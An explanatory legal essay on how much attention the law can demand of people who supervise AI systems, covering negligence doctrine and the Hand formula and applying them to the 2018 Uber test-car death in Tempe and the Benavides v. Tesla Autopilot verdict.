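# How much care can fairly be demanded of a person who supervises an AI system, and how that duty can be enforced

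## What a duty of care is, and what it means to supervise an AI system

A supervisor of an AI system is a person whose task is to watch the system or check its output, and to step in when it fails. The driver of a car that steers and brakes by itself is a supervisor if she still has to keep her eyes on the road. So is a doctor who uses software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays but leaves the diagnosis to him. Both systems are nearly always right, so on most days the supervision changes nothing. Sooner or later a system fails, the supervisor misses it and somebody gets hurt. A court, an employer or a licensing board then has to decide how much attention it was fair to demand.

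In countries whose law descends from English law, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, that decision mostly falls under negligence, which means causing harm by falling below the standard of care. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them.

### What the injured person has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage (Kamin and Rachlinski, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 1995). Suppose a car on automated steering hits a cyclist while its driver is reading a message.

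The driver had a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. She breached it if she fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution that the duty requires in the circumstances. Reading a message at the wheel very likely falls below that standard. The claim also requires causation, meaning that the breach led to the injury. If the cyclist swerved out so late that no driver could have stopped, the driver owes nothing, even though she was careless. Finally, there must be damage, which here is the broken leg. Without an injury, her carelessness would not support a claim.

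The injured person must prove all four elements, but the judge alone usually decides whether a duty exists and which standard applies, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*. The injured person only has to show that each element is more probable than not. A prosecutor who charges the same driver with a crime must prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The reasonable person and the competent colleague

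For most people the standard is the conduct of a reasonable and prudent person in similar circumstances. The classic example is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Neighbours had warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. It did, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defended the result in 1881, arguing that heaven may make allowances for a man born clumsy, but his neighbours suffer just as much from his slips. A person can therefore be legally at fault without being morally to blame, as the encyclopedia's earlier *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) emphasizes.

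Under this standard, a supervising driver who tries hard to stay alert but drifts off anyway gets no credit for trying. The farmer, though, failed at something his neighbours could do. If nearly everybody drifts off after watching a machine for long enough, the reasonable person arguably does too, and the fault may lie more in taking on or assigning the task than in the lapse.

Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but not proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats missed a storm warning because they had no radio receivers. Many other tugs had none either, but the American judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) treats the case as the root of a general rule that courts consider custom but make the final decision about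 what is reasonable.

Doctors have traditionally faced a less demanding standard. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, describes the conventional wisdom that physicians alone may set their own legal standard through their customary practice. Expert witnesses have to tell jurors what that practice is. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, moved away from this rule to a standard of the care that similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances. Custom informs that standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, and juries can sometimes override a customary practice that has fallen behind. American states may adopt the change at different times, as *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* notes, so for now both tests matter.

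The difference could be large for AI. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves weight because it reflects accumulated experience, and that a custom around a new technology reflects very little. At least under the newer rule, a radiologist who follows colleagues' practice with software bought last spring has a weaker defence than one who follows decades of practice with X-rays.

### Why an omission is harder to judge than an act

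Supervisors typically fail by omission, meaning they don't do something they had a duty to do, such as look at the road or read a file. That duty has to be established first, because tort law contains no general duty to rescue, and even a bystander who could easily have helped was usually not obliged to.

Causation is difficult to establish for omissions. If a driver steers into a cyclist, investigators can examine what she did, but if she fails to look, a court has to work out what she would have noticed had she looked and whether she could still have prevented the harm.

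Hand separated these questions in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and soon afterwards six barges broke loose together. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge and sank it. The bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

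Hand thought a bargee on board would not have prevented the collision, since nothing suggested that the two men would have listened if he had protested about the lines. The barge's owner could therefore recover the collision damage in full. But a bargee would have gone below, found the leak and called for help, and two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore left a third of the loss from the sinking with the owner and put a third on each of the two other companies.

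The same reasoning applies to a doctor who never opened a scan. If the tumour was invisible on it, opening it would have changed nothing. *Beyond Individual Fault*, a 2026 article on liability in obstetrics, separates what was ultimately present from what somebody could reasonably have detected at the time. The gap between the two can be wide. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who tested one algorithm against two standards. The algorithm found 82.7% of the abnormalities that expert readers had agreed on from the X-rays alone, but only 69.6% of those that readers marked when they also had a CT scan. Anyone who judges a missed finding by a later CT scan is therefore applying the stricter standard.

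A supervisor can also look and still fail to notice a problem. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. So proving that a supervisor wasn't looking doesn't prove that looking would have helped.

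### The Hand formula

Hand still had to decide whether the bargee's absence was a fault. He made that depend on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Under the Hand formula, a precaution is due when B is less than P × L, that is, when its burden is smaller than the expected harm it prevents. In a crowded wartime harbour, with hurried crews shifting barges all day, Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight. He did not decide whether one was also required at night, and added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". B should include the burden that watching places on the person who does it.

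With supervision, the calculation must also include the share of errors the checker catches, because some will be missed. Suppose a clerk checks an AI system's decisions. Each check costs $20 of the clerk's time, and a missed error costs the person concerned $5,000. The system errs in 2% of cases, and the clerk catches 70% of the errors. A check therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × $5,000 = $70. This is well above $20, so the duty of care requires the check.

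Now the system improves and errs in only 0.2% of cases. The clerk, who now rarely sees an error, catches just 40% of them. A check therefore saves an average of 0.002 × 0.40 × $5,000 = $4, less than the $20 it costs, so the duty of care no longer requires it. Even if the clerk still caught 70% of errors, a check would save only $7. Over 100,000 cases, checking everything would cost $2 million and prevent $400,000 of harm. Yet without the checks, 200 people each lose $5,000, and each is as badly off as someone harmed by a missed error was before the system improved.

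Whether a duty of care requires one precaution does not determine whether it requires others. Suppose the improved system can mark one case in fifty as doubtful, and 5% of those cases are wrong. Checking a marked case saves $100 even at the lower catch rate, so an office that checked nothing would still be negligent.

In other tasks, the checker has no chance of catching an error. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a lawyer's proposal to rework negligence for AI, describes a tool that finds tumours through patterns no human eye can see. Htin, who wrote the paper, says that B, the burden of taking care, approaches infinity for the doctor who is supposed to verify the tool's output. One could also say that the catch rate falls to zero. Either way, the formula cannot justify requiring the doctor to verify the output.

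Scholars disagree about how far courts decide by this arithmetic. Kamin and Rachlinski wrote in 1995 that treatises still used it as the fundamental description of reasonable care, and that judges put it into jury instructions. *Sleight of Hand* argues that the idea of negligence in American common law mostly has nothing to do with cost-justified precautions, but it grants that the cost of a precaution counts against it and the reduction in risk counts in its favour. The clerk's numbers are therefore relevant, though not necessarily decisive.

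The more serious objection is that the formula adds up costs and benefits as though they all fell on one person, when in fact the office saves the $20 and a stranger loses the $5,000. The older Stanford entry observes that people may take risks with their own welfare that they may not take with somebody else's. The legal scholar Richard Posner replies for the economists that if a precaution cost more than it was worth, making the injurer pay only transfers money.

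One alternative is strict liability, under which those who cause harm pay for it however careful they were. In the example, the office would still skip the check, because it would spend $20 to save $4, but it would compensate the 200 victims. Theorists of corrective justice, who hold that tort law exists to repair wrongs between two particular people, object that the economic view cannot explain why this defendant owes this victim anything. Their account does not automatically help the 200 either, because the theorists still need a reason to call the unchecked decision a wrong.

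### Judging after the event

The P in the formula is the probability of the accident before it happened, but courts always estimate it afterwards. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford students. In their scenario, a city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to mind a drawbridge in winter and so prevent a flood that would cost $1,000,000. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Among students who had to decide in advance, 24% would have hired the operator. Others heard practically the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. That share was about the same whether or not the judge told them to beware of hindsight and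 imagine other outcomes (56% with the instruction, 58% without).

These were students deciding alone, without the usual instruction on the burden of proof, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real juries. But professional training does not seem to remove the gap. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. The judges who knew the outcome found the harm more foreseeable and more often found negligence.

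*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from a related error, outcome bias, which is the assumption that whoever caused an accident must have been careless. Outcome bias also occurs outside court. In *Investigators are human too* (2025), a study of how people judge patient-safety incidents, participants assigned more responsibility to staff when the outcome was worse, although they did not rate those incidents as more avoidable.

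Hindsight is especially likely to distort judgments about missed findings on scans. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who missed it. Oeberst and Goeckenjan discuss a partial remedy, which is to give the expert witness only the information that the defendant had at the time. Supervisors of AI badly need a similar protection, because a court never sees the 499 cases out of 500 that the clerk got right, only the one with the error, which has already been marked.

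### What is particular about watching a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a simulated fire that Htin cites, people followed a robot guide that had malfunctioned earlier and ignored a clearly marked exit. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events while passively watching. Htin sees it in the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, when the pilots did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. A single crash can illustrate this decline, but experiments on drivers are better evidence for it.

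A driver's duties depend on the car's level of automation, which engineers and lawyers classify using a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must resume control when the car signals for it (a takeover request). Looking at a phone can therefore be a breach at Level 2 but proper at Level 3, where the main concern is a driver's failure to respond to a takeover request.

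### Who can enforce the duty

Criminal charges are the harshest way to enforce a duty of care. The state brings them, and the person convicted must serve the sentence personally, with no insurance to cover it. Only a victim can claim damages, but an insurer can pay them. Professional discipline applies to people who need a licence to work. A doctor, for example, may face both a lawsuit and a reprimand from the medical board over the same mistake. Professional discipline does not apply to ordinary drivers or to most of the engineers who build AI systems, since computer science, as Hurwitz and Lu note, is not a licensed profession.

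Regulators can fine an organisation for lacking a safeguard, often before anyone is hurt. Technical monitoring can also help before harm occurs. For example, sensors in a car can track the driver's hands, eyes or head for signs of inattention and set off a warning while there is still time to look up.

Insurance is the least visible of these means. Htin argues that insurers apply the Hand formula through their prices, because a firm will adopt a safety measure that costs less than it saves in premiums. But unless premiums rise with the supervisor's carelessness, insurance also weakens the threat of damages, because the insurer pays them.

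## The test driver in Tempe: a criminal charge for failing to watch

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She pleaded guilty to a crime five years later, but no prosecutor charged Uber.

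Uber wanted to build a car that would need no driver on mapped routes, but during the tests Vasquez had the same duty as the driver of a partially automated (Level 2) car. The fullest account of how she performed that duty is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign legal fault. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

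### What the car detected

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
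| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, expected to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; emergency | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking on hold | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
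| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not determine that the object was crossing the road. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The software classed a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but she got no signal that the second had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the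 delay, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo also avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

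### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez looked. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to streaming records, her account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

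Her lawyers dispute this. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that Vasquez had two phones with her. They say that her personal phone lay on the passenger seat, that she was only listening to the show, and that Uber allowed this. They say the phone near her right knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow a constant stream of messages. They add that the board relied on mistaken police findings.

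Vasquez had given the board a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet through which operators reported events. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it, which damages her credibility but doesn't settle which phone she was looking at. Her eyes were off the road in every version, but an operator who reads her employer's messages is much less to blame than one who watches television.

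### Whether watching would have helped

As with the absent bargee in *Carroll Towing*, Vasquez's lapse matters legally only if paying attention would have made a difference. The NTSB found that nothing blocked her view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, starting when the car was 350 feet away. Four nights later, the police re-created the scene with an officer in dark clothing holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the same SUV, could see her from 637 feet, a distance the car would cover in about ten seconds at 44 mph. But he was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian, so the test doesn't establish that a driver would have noticed one who was visible at that distance.

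The video from the car's forward camera gives the opposite impression, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggests.

The board's own estimate is more careful than either. Drivers in a curve mostly watch their own lane, so even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg until the car came out of the curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. The board calculated that the driver had 1.9 seconds from that point to start braking fully, or 3.5 seconds from the first radar detection.

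These figures look cautious. They seem to subtract the entire 2.1 seconds that a stop takes, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. A full stop from 44 mph needs about 70 feet, which leaves roughly 2.6 seconds to react after the curve. Braking later would still have softened the impact.

Marc Green, an expert on human factors, objects on his site Visual Expert that the police ignored the large, documented losses of performance among people who supervise self-driving cars. A supervisor may well need longer to react than an ordinary driver. Even so, it seems more likely than not that a supervisor watching the road would have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. That would be enough for a civil claim, but a homicide charge requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the supervisor would have prevented the death, which is harder to establish.

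### How Uber supervised its supervisors

When Vasquez started training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both tasks to one operator, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Uber said this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October.

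Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel and covered the rule in the first week of training. But operators did not sign it separately, and the company seldom checked whether they followed it. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers usually watched the video only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber classed this as a critical infraction, which was supposed to lead to dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number of violators was probably higher, because managers so rarely checked.

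The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. If her earlier shifts resembled her last one, a single spot-check could have exposed the problem. Uber had relied heavily on colleagues to report violations, but then it stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat.

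Under the Hand formula, these omissions are hard to defend. The cameras were already installed, so checking a sample of the video would have taken some hours of a manager's time. A second operator was a larger expense because it meant another wage, but Uber had paid that wage until that autumn. The formula weighs these burdens against the risk that a car with unfinished software would hit someone at 45 mph.

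When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second operator back and installed cameras to monitor the driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, after moving its own radars to another frequency, and no longer delayed braking in emergencies. Hindsight makes such precautions look more obvious than they were, but Uber knew about the 18 violators before the crash.

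### Probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three contributing failures by Uber: "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency". It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other two contributing factors were "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Signs prohibited crossing there, though decorative brickwork on the median looked like a path.

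Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. The board called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and wrote that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the board still named her as the probable cause after this analysis, and Uber as only a contributing factor.

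This criticism has some merit, but complacency doesn't fully support Green's argument. It can explain why Vasquez felt safe looking away, but it doesn't show that she was unable to watch the road. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes and showed no sign of fatigue. The order in which the board listed the causes also shouldn't matter much. The board assigned no percentages, and an investigator focused on preventing the next crash could reasonably have listed Uber first.

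### From negligent homicide to endangerment

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had partnered with Uber, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. They therefore passed the case to Yavapai County. Its county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She sent the rest of the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

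Polk's office gave no reasons for clearing Uber, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. One likely reason is that Arizona had hardly any rules for Uber to break. The state did not require an application or safety plan before a test. From 1 March 2018, it required written declarations that the cars could, for example, bring themselves to a safe stop if the software failed, but only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Drivers, by contrast, had to take due care to avoid pedestrians and were forbidden to watch a screen at the wheel, so a prosecutor could point to a rule that Vasquez had allegedly broken. To convict Uber, she would have had to build a case from staffing decisions and software settings and prove that they caused the death even though an employee had disobeyed the phone rule.

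That difficulty doesn't show that Uber behaved acceptably. Prosecutors could have argued that the company knew of the violations and removed a safeguard anyway. Without Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether she considered and rejected that argument.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. The county attorney, Allister Adel, treated the case as distracted driving. In a statement quoted by 12News, she said that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for operating the car safely.

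Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment before trial, on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completed the probation, the conviction could become a misdemeanour. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash would eventually happen with only one person in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, answered that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

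In Arizona, negligent homicide requires that the defendant caused a death by failing to perceive a substantial risk, and that this failure was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done. Endangerment requires recklessness, which means knowing of the risk and disregarding it, but it does not require a death. Because of the plea, prosecutors did not have to prove that an attentive supervisor would have saved Herzberg. The plea is also weak evidence about the two phones, because a defendant who faces prison has good reason to accept probation whatever the truth is.

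Vasquez also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect a machine in a similar way. When a complex system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had only limited control over it, while the technology and its designers appear not to be at fault.

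One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored problems with clogged filters for some time. The press nevertheless blamed human error in its headlines.

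Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane and never recovered. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later in the story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

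Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its software rather than the technicians, who could not have known about the fault. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The Tempe crash fits that description. The police released video of Vasquez looking down and gasping, and within days the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Elish wrote before the board's final report and the criminal charge. She questioned whether the role of safety driver was reasonable, but did not claim that Vasquez was innocent. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she suspects that these perceptions influence the law.

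In one respect, Vasquez had plenty of control. Herzberg was visible through the windscreen, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level. The brake and the steering wheel worked, and touching either would have switched off the software. Vasquez knew the phone rule, had trained with dummies that stepped into the road, and had driven this route 73 times. If she was watching television, she chose to neglect the main task Uber paid her to do, and neither a staff shortage nor a software flaw forced that choice. Herzberg was entitled to a driver who watched the road. Rachel Mitchell, Adel's successor, made the same point after the plea when she said that safety must come first whatever technology a car has.

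But Vasquez had no control over the conditions that made her lapse so dangerous. Uber decided that she would work alone, that nobody would routinely check the video and that Volvo's automatic emergency braking would be off. It designed software that tracked an unidentified object for more than four seconds without alerting her. Brady's phrase about "one job" is also not quite right, because Uber had given Vasquez a second task, on the tablet, that required her to look away from the road now and then. Uber could also have foreseen her lapse, because it had caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule.

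Vasquez deserved blame for looking away, at least on the board's account of the facts, so the idea of a moral crumple zone fails as a defence of her. It does work as a criticism of how the case ended, because she did not deserve to be the only one held criminally responsible. Arizona's rules strengthen that criticism, because a company that put a person in the seat had to declare less to the state. But the idea does not fit the case perfectly. The NTSB criticised Uber at length and in public, and the settlement presumably cost the company money, so the technology hardly came away looking sound.

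### If her mind had merely wandered

Vasquez might have failed to notice Herzberg even if she had been facing the road with both phones in her bag. People can miss what is in front of them even when they are searching hard, as the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla did. A later section describes experiments on how well drivers can supervise a car and how others judge them when they fail.

A charge of negligent homicide would then depend on whether her failure was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done in her position. She was repeating a familiar route in a car that usually drove itself without trouble, and the NTSB considers humans very poor at this kind of monitoring. Most people would sooner or later lapse in the same way, so her failure was hardly a gross deviation. Endangerment fits even less well, because it requires consciously disregarding a risk, which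 a person who is daydreaming does not do.

The best argument for charging her anyway is an analogy with drivers who fall asleep. Courts blame them for driving on when they felt drowsy, not for what happened while they slept. A supervisor who notices that she has stopped taking in the road could likewise end the run. A month before the crash, Uber had reminded managers that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. But drivers usually get some warning before they fall asleep, whereas people tend to notice that their mind has wandered only once it has come back, so there may be no earlier decision to blame her for.

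Prosecutors should therefore not have charged such a driver unless she had ignored clear warning signs. The threat of prison may persuade an operator to put her phone away, but it cannot keep her attention on an uneventful road for 39 minutes. Herzberg's family would still have had a civil remedy. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, and if a court decided that even a reasonable supervisor would have stopped paying attention, the family could still argue that Uber was negligent to rely on a supervisor.

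The version her lawyers gave is harder to judge. An operator who reads work messages at 44 mph chooses to look away, but if her employer requires her to read them, she is choosing between two duties. Such a requirement would have made a prison sentence for her difficult to justify and the decision to clear Uber much harder to defend. It would also have contradicted Uber's ban on phones, which is a reason to doubt the claim but not to dismiss it. A jury could have examined the messages and the video together, but the plea meant there was no trial.

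## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault between driver and manufacturer

Thirteen months after the Tempe crash, another car under partial automation killed a woman in Florida. Her family sued the manufacturer, and a jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Dividing fault by percentage, called comparative fault, allows a civil court to blame the supervisor for most of the harm and still make the company pay for some of it.

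### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is Tesla's name for a Level 2 system that steers within the lane and controls the speed. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and went 62 mph while the car continued to steer. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

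Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

Most of these facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial. McGee conceded that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing prevented him from stopping. He also knew that the car was not self-driving and that reacting to stop signs was his job. Both sides agreed that an attentive supervisor could have avoided the crash or made it less severe,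 whereas in the Tempe case people could still argue about whether one would have prevented the death.

But McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car. Tesla's records showed he had supervised it badly for months. Autopilot warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and disabled itself for the rest of the drive if they ignored too many warnings. McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in three months. He frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla had evidence of the problem before the fatal crash, as Uber did before the one in Tempe.

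The car had also detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply its emergency brakes. According to one of the plaintiffs' experts, it detected the sign from 61 metres away. When a Tesla expert rebuilt the scene for tests, he put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign. At 62 mph, the car would cover the combined distance of about 103 metres in 3.7 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to look up and brake would have had about 61 metres left, and a hard stop from that speed takes roughly 55. An alarm when the car detected the sign might therefore have narrowly prevented the collision. The driver, who was feeling around on the floor, would probably have reacted more slowly, but he could still have reduced the impact.

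### What Tesla was accused of

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla mainly under strict product liability, so they had to prove that the car was defective but not that Tesla had been careless. McGee settled with them separately and was not a defendant at the trial. Before the trial, Judge Bloom dismissed two of their four claims, one because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design, and the other because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The remaining claims were defective design and failure to warn.

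Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. This second test is close to the Hand formula.

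The plaintiffs alleged three defects. The manual restricted automated steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. The car measured his attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel, so it detected no lapse in the last 20 seconds, when he was steering with one hand and searching with the other. The car also neither warned him nor braked for the obstacles it had detected.

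In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that the car was as good as any on sale in 2019. Of the more than 70 models with driver assistance, only one, a Cadillac, limited it to approved roads (geofencing), and only four used a camera to watch the driver. Tesla also argued that no car would have braked at that speed, in the dark, for the side of a vehicle parked outside its lane, least of all with the driver's foot on the accelerator. Emergency braking at the time was designed to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, because a more sensitive system would also brake for threats that weren't there. The detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

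This defence is convincing for the brakes, since the plaintiffs apparently never named a car that would have stopped. It is weaker for the other two alleged defects, because the Cadillac and the four cars with cameras show that both precautions were feasible in 2019. Bloom also noted, much as Hand had in *The T.J. Hooper*, that compliance with industry standards is evidence, not proof, that a product was not defective. Tesla can fairly reply that the Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which gave its maker more reason to restrict where they did so.

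The cheapest precaution required no maps or cameras. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist who testified for the plaintiffs, said that Tesla could have disabled automated steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Under Tesla's actual system, a driver could cancel the lockout by parking for a moment. Tesla later issued a recall over Autopilot's attention checks, and Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on autonomous systems, thought that the recall's remedy would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot by the day of the crash.

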